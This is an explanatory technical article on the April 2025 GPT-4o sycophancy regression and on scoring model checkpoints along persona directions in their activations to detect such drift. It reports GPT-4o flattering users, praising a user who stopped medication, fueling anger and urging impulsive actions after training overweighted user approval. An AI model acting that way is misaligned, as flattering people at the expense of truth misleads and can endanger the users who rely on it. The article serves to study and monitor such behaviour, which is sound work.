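# Using persona directions to analyse sycophancy and personality regressions in language models

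## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025

Companies regularly replace the language models behind their chatbots, and a new version can differ from the old one in manner as well as ability, for example by being warmer, blunter or more likely to flatter. An unwanted change of this kind is a personality regression. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and the updated version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

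Researchers have proposed looking for such changes inside the model. As a language model reads and writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A persona direction is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or hostility. In principle, a developer could score each new version of a model along that direction and check whether the score jumps. This might have helped with GPT-4o, depending on what kind of failure it was.

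### The four days

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It expected users to find the change subtle, so it gave the update little publicity. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from 29 April.

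People mostly remember GPT-4o's flattery. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced its reply to a Reddit user who planned to sell excrement on a stick. The model called the plan "genius" and, the user reported, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more serious reports. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are individual users' posts, so they don't show how often such replies occurred. But OpenAI itself described nearly as wide a range of behaviour. It wrote that besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Praising a silly business plan and encouraging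 someone in a rage may not be the same trait, so a test built for one could miss the other.

The update shipped new weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to an input, as the AI researcher Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Someone with access to the old and new checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, could therefore compare them under an identical prompt. The system prompt seemed to be the cause for a day or two, but OpenAI later confirmed that its original wording had not caused the problem. An OpenAI employee had written that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Willison (2025) had compared leaked copies of the prompts from before and after the Sunday fix. The old prompt contained the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one contained "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic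 flattery".

The earlier checkpoint was a flawed baseline, though. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff knew the April version as HH and that OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. *M-CARE* (2026), which writes up AI failures in the style of clinical case reports, treats the model before the update as not pathologically sycophantic, but it relies on OpenAI's public communications for this case. If the newspaper's sources are right, comparing HH with GG means comparing a very sycophantic checkpoint with a somewhat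 sycophantic one, which would understate how far the model had moved over its last two updates.

### How training sets a model's manner

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a large body of writing and has no consistent style of its own. Post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two stages, turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

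The reward usually has several parts. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Some of these are hard to define with rules, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer decides how much weight to give each signal, and the finished model's character depends on those weights.

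OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

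This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was or how heavily it weighted the new one, and its posts report no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Lambert guesses that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. OpenAI's two posts are also not entirely consistent. The first describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how the company trains its models, while the second presents the thumbs reward as new.

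### How a slight preference grows

The general mechanism has stronger support than the particular diagnosis. Evidence for it goes back at least to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer in each pair human raters had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

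Six points may look too small to ruin a model's character. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how it could. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the standard set-up, training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal solution to that trade-off has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

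Here β stands for optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes towards reward. In an invented example, a user states a mistaken belief. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. Raters who see one answer of each kind pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind, converts that into a difference in reward by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), which is about 0.20 in favour of agreement. Training then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by e^(0.20β).

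| Optimisation pressure (β) | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

No rater pool in this example favours agreement by more than 55 to 45, yet under strong pressure the model almost always agrees. The direction of the preference matters more than its size. If raters had picked the agreeing answer 45% of the time, the same training at β = 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

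The arithmetic also applies to OpenAI's account of one signal weakening another. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.10 higher than agreement, while a reward built on user feedback scores agreement 0.20 higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, corrections keep a net lead of 0.04, and at β = 10 agreement falls from 20% to 14%. With equal weights, agreement leads by 0.05 and rises from 20% to 29%, so changing the weights alone reverses the effect of training.

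Real training only approximates this formula, and even under the formula, a model that almost never agrees with a given mistake may still rarely do so after training. If it starts by agreeing one time in a thousand, β = 10 in the first example leaves the rate below one in a hundred. Shapira and colleagues therefore checked how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They used a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more replies, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement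 had earned more, and less sycophantic on the rest.

So the same pressure can make answers more flattering on some questions and more truthful on others. Sharma and colleagues had found that optimising answers against the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 similarly increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute to it.

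*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human raters favour agreement less strongly than the simple story implies. The team, at Meta, graded answers from three collections of human preferences and checked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival. In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. In all three collections, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness, and much of the lean towards agreement came from cases where the user was right.

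The collections disagree on cases where the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreement. This may be partly due to who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people tend to like seeing their misconceptions confirmed. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs buttons are likewise rating answers to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways and none includes ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, so the size of the bias in OpenAI's signal remains unknown.

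Memory was also part of the April update, and some independent evidence suggests it can increase sycophancy. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. A developer who tests a model without any user history would miss this increase.

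### What the checks showed

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check before release. One was offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI says these "generally looked good", including the ones that tested behaviour. None of the tests that informed the launch decision specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

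Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help and with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI mentions no warning from them, which is unsurprising because giving sincere users too much encouragement is a different problem from misuse.

In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Users liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH stood out among a handful of finalists, and that users who had it were more likely to come back daily. But the test was hardly an independent check, because it counted thumbs-up among its measures of success and training had already rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up. If users' approval was misleading during training,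 the test results were open to the same error.

Expert testers also talk to each candidate at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

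OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over the unease of a few experienced people. Lambert finds this easy to understand, since AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores and a hunch is hard to defend against good scores. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good.

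A score on a persona direction would be one such proxy measurement, and it might have given the testers a quantitative result of their own. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy using only the model's answers, without examining its internals. Anthropic had built a behavioural test for sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs publicly in 2023.

### Flagging and explaining

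Could measuring activations have flagged the April update before release? A separate question is whether it could explain the update, by showing what had changed inside the model and which of the combined changes was responsible. To flag an update, a score computed from activations only has to rise reliably when behaviour gets worse and stay the same when it does not. Explaining the update requires more, because a score can rise alongside a behaviour without having anything to do with its cause.

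Nobody outside OpenAI can settle either question on GPT-4o itself, because computing a model's activations requires its weights, and GPT-4o's are closed. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and its *Deprecations* page lists 17 February as the removal date for "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API. Campaigners have asked for the weights, according to an October 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One coalition wants the March 2025 version, which would not include the update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI had not responded at the time of the report. A projection measures how far a model's activations lie along a persona direction, and as of early December 2026 none appears to have been published for any GPT-4o checkpoint. The available evidence comes from other models, mostly ones with open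 weights, in which researchers can extract a direction, retrain the model and check whether the projection and the behaviour change together.

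## What a persona direction is and how it is extracted

Anyone with access to a model's weights can extract a persona direction from about a hundred sample responses. They subtract the model's average activation when it does not show a trait from its average activation when it does. Choosing the two sets of responses takes more care, because the direction will include any difference between them, even one unrelated to the trait.

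### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation. Because each layer adds to the stream, later layers can use information added by earlier ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers that pass information this way using only a few dimensions of the stream.

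An activation with 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in that space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the point lies in that direction. The idea gained support from older models of word meaning, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

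*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test data for each claim. Their survey lists evidence that sycophancy is represented linearly in Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, so a direction is a reasonable working assumption for this trait, though it should be checked again in each new model.

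The choice of concept also affects how well a direction works. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers got 62–75% of squares right when they looked for a direction that separated black discs from white ones, and 99% when they looked for one that separated "my disc" from "your disc". The model had encoded the information in different terms from the ones they first tried. "Sycophancy" is likewise a human label, and a model may not divide up its behaviour in the same way.

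### From a description to a direction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later papers follow their pipeline closely. The pipeline starts with a short description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a sycophantic character as one who adjusts stated beliefs to suit the listener. A language model or a researcher then uses the description to write pairs of system prompts. Each pair has one prompt that elicits the trait, such as an instruction to agree with the user whatever the facts, and one that suppresses it, such as an instruction to put accuracy first.

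The next ingredient is a set of questions that leave room for the trait to appear. One of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' scenarios asks whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. They combined 20 such scenarios with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 combinations. (They studied base models, which don't reliably follow system prompts, so they replaced the prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex.)

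The model then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second language model (the LLM judge) scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and again for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept only answers that scored at least 50 on both. Without this filter, honest answers from a model that ignored the instruction to flatter would still count towards the "sycophantic" average, and the difference between the two averages would shrink or become less clear. The filter can also remove most of the data. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited an "evil" persona through character descriptions, 72% of the generated pairs passed, but only 14% passed when they used snippets of dialogue. Sometimes a safety-trained model refuses to produce any examples of the trait, as Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found with "evil" in one open model in *What Models Express, Suppress, and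 Resist*.

For each surviving answer, the researcher records the activation at every response token and averages them. As *SYNC* (2026) notes, this reduces each response to one point per layer, so a single gushing sentence in a long, otherwise sober answer barely changes the average. Some researchers take activations from the prompt instead. *Persona Matters* computed two variants, one averaged over the prompt and one from its final token. Both capture the model's state before it has written anything.

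The last step is the subtraction. At layer ℓ,

v_ℓ = (mean activation of trait responses) − (mean activation of non-trait responses)

A made-up example with only two dimensions shows what the result can and cannot register. Suppose the trait responses average (3, 1) and the non-trait responses average (1, 1). Subtracting gives v = (2, 0), which points along the horizontal axis. Now a new response arrives at (2.5, 4). Its projection onto v is

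(2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.5

The non-trait average projects to 1 and the trait average to 3, so the new response lies three-quarters of the way from one to the other. The response is also 3 units above both averages in the second coordinate, which does not affect the projection. It is therefore further from either average than they are from each other. The projection does not show that the response is unlike a typical response of either kind.

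### Choosing a layer

Each layer yields its own direction, and researchers usually pick one from the middle of the model. The most thorough way to choose is to test every layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added each layer's vector in turn to find the layer where the model's answers changed most. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar sweep on Qwen3-8B and chose layer 20. Others skip the search. *Persona Matters*, for example, fixed the layer at about half the model's depth for every trait.

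Nobody has fully explained why the middle layers work best. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem, and the mathematical arguments for linear directions don't resolve it because they cover only the final layer. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues discuss, layer 15 was best for both steering and detecting sycophancy and several other traits. The best layer for steering won't necessarily be the best for monitoring, though, because a steering search finds the layer where steering changes the text most, while a monitor needs the layer where the projection best separates bad responses from good ones.

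### Steering as a check

A difference between two averages may play no causal role in the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text.

new activation = old activation + c × v

If v affects sycophancy, a positive coefficient c should make the answers more sycophantic and a negative one less so, without turning them into nonsense.

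In one such check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, the sycophancy direction passed easily. At layer 20 and a coefficient of +2, the judge's average sycophancy score rose from 4 to 90, while coherence was still 86. Beyond a coefficient of about ±3, the model stopped writing coherently and the judge's sycophancy scores meant little.

The effect of a coefficient of 2 varies between models because it depends on the length of v and on how large the model's activations normally are. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) scaled all their vectors to the same length and still needed a coefficient of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B, while 200 was enough on Qwen 3 32B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead express the size of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length. Even then, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024)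 points out, adding a fixed amount ignores how much of the behaviour was already present, so two conversations given the same addition can end up with different amounts of it.

A steering check also needs a comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues tested ten random vectors and measured sycophancy as the model's preference, on a logarithmic scale, for the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. On Gemma, the random vectors lowered this preference by only 0.15 on average, and the reductions from the three role vectors of main interest were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger than that average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76, though their effects varied widely, and the reductions from the same three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Part of the apparent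 success on Qwen may therefore come from general disruption of the model. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the rise from 4 to 90, since a random push would be unlikely to produce fluent flattery.

### The older recipe

Before persona vectors, the standard method was contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues developed for Llama 2. It also takes a difference of averages, but from labelled pairs of prewritten answers rather than the model's own responses. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter A and once by B. One letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other its opposite. The model processes both versions, and the researcher subtracts one activation from the other at the position of the letter. The steering vector is the average of these differences over many questions. For sycophancy, Panickssery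 and colleagues took their questions from the test that Anthropic built in 2022, and Kelkar and colleagues used about 2,000 pairs from the same source.

This method controls for topic, wording and length because the two texts in each pair differ by a single letter, and whatever they share cancels in the subtraction. The effect of the letter itself remains. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by whether the letter was A or B, while separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the model's layers. If the sycophantic answer is A as often as B, the letter's contribution should average out. But the pairs contain no flattering prose, warmth or validation of anyone's feelings. A direction built from them captures the choice of an option that matches the user's stated views, which is only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

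Chen and colleagues' pipeline uses the model's own prose, so it can pick up tone as well as agreement. Any other habits that accompany the tone, such as longer answers or more exclamation marks, also go into the average. If the system prompt is still in the context when the researcher records the activations, part of the difference may reflect the instruction to flatter. That would complicate comparisons between checkpoints, because a model that has become sycophantic through training has received no such instruction.

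Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much some of these choices matter. They extracted "evil" directions from one model in three ways, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every pair scored below 0.5. All three directions made the model more evil, but in different ways. The one from descriptions made it lash out more when challenged, and the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of a cause. Changing the judge made much less difference. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model, the new direction for each of the four traits they studied had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original. For a developer who wants a dependable sycophancy direction, the choice of prompts probably matters more than the choice of judge.

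With the older method, steering for sycophancy worked on open-ended questions but only partly on multiple-choice ones. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.63 on held-out multiple-choice questions. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered this to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered it slightly, to 0.60, even though the vector had been extracted from questions in the same format. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the answers as more sycophantic when the vector was added and less sycophantic when it was subtracted. When a user proposed eating nothing but dessert, the smaller Llama 2 called it "a great idea" with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Panickssery and colleagues ran the multiple-choice comparison at layer 13, slightly below the layer that usually works best for the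 larger model, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

*SYNC* also tests BiPO, which trains the vector directly instead of computing it by averaging. BiPO freezes the model's weights and adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the trait responses more likely and subtracting it makes their opposites more likely. Because the vector is trained for steering, projecting an ordinary, unsteered response onto it might not measure anything.

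### Why good steering does not guarantee good measurement

Averaged directions have a similar problem. Steering changes the activations and tests whether later layers use a feature, by checking the resulting text. Measurement computes a number from unchanged activations and tests whether the feature is present in them. Lee and colleagues treat presence and use as separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

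Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain mathematically why infinitely many different vectors can steer a model equally well. Adding a small steering vector v to the activation changes the output by approximately J × v, where J is a matrix that describes how the model's next-token scores respond to changes in the activation. There are usually some directions to which the scores hardly respond. Adding any of these to v leaves J × v, and so the text, essentially unchanged.

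They do not measure equally well, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the later layers ignore the vertical coordinate. Steering with (2, 0) and steering with (2, 2) then produce identical text, but the projections differ:

| | Position | Projection onto (2, 0) | Projection onto (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trait average | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Trait average | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| New response | (2.5, 4) | 2.5 | 4.6 |

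The new response measures as slightly less sycophantic than a typical trait response along the first direction and far more sycophantic along the second, but the second result is due entirely to a coordinate that has no effect on what the model writes. The extraction formula picks one of these vectors, (2, 0), but a steering check could not show that this is the better one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. They extracted directions for five traits, including agreeableness, from two open models, once by taking a difference of averages and once by finding the direction of greatest variation. The two directions in each pair had a cosine between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with either one gave similar trait scores. In the most extreme case, the two vectors for positive sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions. It would be strange if both made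 text more cheerful, and similar scores are also what one would expect if neither vector had much effect at that strength.

Kelkar and colleagues tested role vectors from an existing library, which had been extracted without sycophancy labels. On Gemma, at least, these vectors clearly beat random ones. Compared with a contrastive vector built to target sycophancy, the vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge achieved on average 68% of the reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. On Gemma, Skeptic cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, against 8.9 for the contrastive vector. All the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the contrastive vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Making a model more sceptical is an effective way to make it less sycophantic, but a low score on a scepticism scale doesn't necessarily measure sycophancy, since a model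 can be unsceptical in many ways that involve no flattery.

A direction can also detect something reliably without controlling the related behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about places and things that do not exist. A direction computed as a difference of averages separated invented names from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But adding that direction made the model invent more answers instead of declining to give one. A second direction, which promoted words typical of refusals, did change the behaviour, but its AUROC for detection was only about 0.7. The two directions were almost perpendicular. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single direction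 worked for both detection and control.

Sycophancy might be closer to either case. Galeone and colleagues' detector picked up that the name in the question was made up, while their steering direction concerned how to respond to it. A persona direction comes from responses that already display the behaviour, so detection and control should be more closely related. But other work suggests that the two can be separate. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) examined features that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations, and distinguished those that respond to a concept in the input from those that change the output. Amplifying a feature that responded to the word "primary" only made the model repeat "school". According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), earlier work had found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept and those that control it. *What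 Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between a behaviour's positive and negative activations explained 0.2% of the variation in how well its vector steered.

Measurement therefore needs a separate test of whether the projection changes with the amount of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) ran a simple version, using a language model to write system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level. The projections rose roughly in a straight line with the level. This is better evidence that a direction can measure a trait than any steering result. But it is a fairly easy test, because the trait came from written instructions, as it does during extraction. A direction that tracks flattery requested in a prompt might not track flattery that a model learned in training.

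## How to score a checkpoint on a persona direction

To compare two versions of a model, a developer extracts the direction from one of them, the reference, then runs both on the same prompts and compares their average projections onto that direction. If the developer extracted a new direction from each version, a change in the score could come from the model or from the direction, and it would be hard to tell which.

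Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to study small open models. They were looking for emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly in general. They extracted directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, from each model before fine-tuning, then measured the model along them every ten training steps. The same procedure can compare two finished releases by treating each as a checkpoint.

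The score is a difference from a reference, so if the reference is already somewhat sycophantic, as GG may have been, the score understates how sycophantic the checkpoint is. Scoring several past releases would reduce this problem and show how much the score normally changes between updates.

### The drift formula

Let u be the persona direction scaled to a length of 1, and let a(x) be a checkpoint's activation on prompt x, at a chosen layer and token. The projection is a(x) · u, and the change between the two checkpoints is the drift:

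drift = average over prompts of [a_new(x) · u − a_ref(x) · u]

Nghiem and colleagues average the activations over all prompts before projecting. Projecting each prompt separately and then averaging gives the same drift, but it also shows how much the change varies between prompts, which a developer needs to know to judge whether the drift could be due to chance.

Suppose a developer runs both checkpoints on 100 prompts (the numbers here are invented). The reference projections average 4.0 and the new ones 4.6, each with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the drift is 0.6. Because both checkpoints saw the same prompts, the relevant spread is that of the 100 differences. If their standard deviation is 1.6, then

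standard error = 1.6 / √100 = 0.16

and the 95% interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.16, or about 0.29 to 0.91. The rise is unlikely to be an accident of which prompts the developer picked. Treating the two sets of projections as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.28 and an interval from 0.05 to 1.15. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts score high on both checkpoints, and subtraction removes what they share.

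The standard error does not include uncertainty from the choice of direction, which depends on the extraction prompts. An update can also have an interval above zero without being bad, because most training moves activations somewhat. Even harmless fine-tuning caused substantial drift in Nghiem and colleagues' longer runs. A drift of 0.6 is easier to interpret when compared with the drifts of earlier updates that caused no complaints.

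### Choices that change the score

The prompts can be neutral or resemble real use. Nghiem and colleagues wrote 115 prompts that do not mention the traits: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 "adversarial" ones, some of which press the model to agree with the user. A broad set is useful for detecting general change. But sycophancy mostly appears when a user has a belief or a plan at stake, and a question about how neural networks learn gives a model little opportunity to flatter. Suppose only the 15 adversarial prompts bring out sycophancy, and the projection rises by one standard deviation on those and stays the same on the rest. Averaged over all 115 prompts, the rise is 0.13 standard deviations. With the spread in the example above, that is less than two standard errors, so the developer might dismiss it. Reporting a separate average for each kind of prompt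 would avoid this.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) used real requests for advice instead. They trained models to vary between comforting and challenging people, and tested them on 1,652 situations from Reddit, Stack Exchange, a counselling site and a careers site. These requests are closer to the conversations in which GPT-4o went wrong. But the developer has to keep the sample fixed, because comparing last month's conversations with the old model to this month's with the new one would mix changes in the model with changes in what people ask. Some of the prompts should also include a user profile or past conversations, because memory was part of the April update.

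The next choice is which token to read. Reading the last token of the prompt takes less compute, because the model does not have to generate a reply, and the result does not depend on one randomly sampled answer. Nghiem and colleagues read this token. However, a model can represent something at that point and never act on it. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on the last prompt token of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The classifier identified 75% of the situations in which human advisers had challenged the person, while the model's replies offered a constructive challenge in only 5% of them.

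Averaging over the response tokens more closely reflects what users see, but it makes the score depend on the answer's length and organisation. In Kumar and colleagues' data, projections related to pushback tended to be higher early in a response, and those for optimism higher later. A checkpoint whose only change is a longer closing paragraph might therefore score as more optimistic. They averaged over at most the first 1,024 tokens, and a shorter cut-off would hold length more nearly constant. The direction should come from the same token positions the developer scores, as it did in both studies.

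Raw projections also need a scale. The typical size of an activation varied about 80-fold between the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, so they divided each drift by the length of the model's average activation before fine-tuning. If that length were 60 in the invented example, the drift of 0.6 would be 1% of it. Kumar and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the reference projections, which gives 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3. This compares the drift with ordinary differences between conversations, but the result depends on the prompts. On a narrower set, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same drift would count as 0.6. Dividing by activation length depends less on how varied the prompts are, but it doesn't show whether a 1% drift is large.

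Neither scale corrects for a change in the overall size of the activations. If training makes every activation 10% longer without changing its direction, the reference average of 4.0 becomes 4.4, and a drift of 0.4 appears even though the model's representation of the trait hasn't changed relative to everything else. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that activation sizes varied widely between checkpoints during pretraining, especially early on, so they scaled their steering to activation length. Scores can be adjusted similarly by dividing each checkpoint's projections by its own typical activation length before subtracting. If the drift then disappears, it was mostly a change of size.

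The last choice is whether to include the product's system prompt. None of these three teams compared scores with and without a system prompt. Nghiem and colleagues kept each model's chat format fixed, and Kumar and colleagues used the same advice prompt throughout. Running both checkpoints under an identical prompt isolates the effect of the weights, while running each under the prompt it shipped with measures what users received. The April episode is a good reason to do both, since OpenAI changed the weights first and the prompt a few days later. Testing the old and new weights under each of the old and new prompts takes only four runs.

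A system prompt can change the projection even when the response stays the same. Kumar and colleagues gave a model a fixed response to read, with and without a description in the prompt of the approach a human adviser had taken, and found that the description shifted the activations on that response. An instruction to avoid flattery, like the one OpenAI added on the Sunday night, might likewise change a sycophancy score even if the response is identical.

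### New text or new processing

A score computed from responses can rise because the new checkpoint writes different text, for example with more praise in it. It can also rise when the text is much the same, because training changed the weights that compute the activations, but users don't see that change.

A developer can separate the two by having one model read the other's responses. A language model computes activations for any text it receives, whether or not it wrote that text. If the reference model reads both sets of responses, it acts as a frozen reader. The weights are then the same in both readings, so any difference in the projection must come from the text. Kumar and colleagues define the result as

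frozen-reader shift = average of {[a_ref(x, y_new) − a_ref(x, y_ref)] · u} / standard deviation of {a_ref(x, y_ref) · u}
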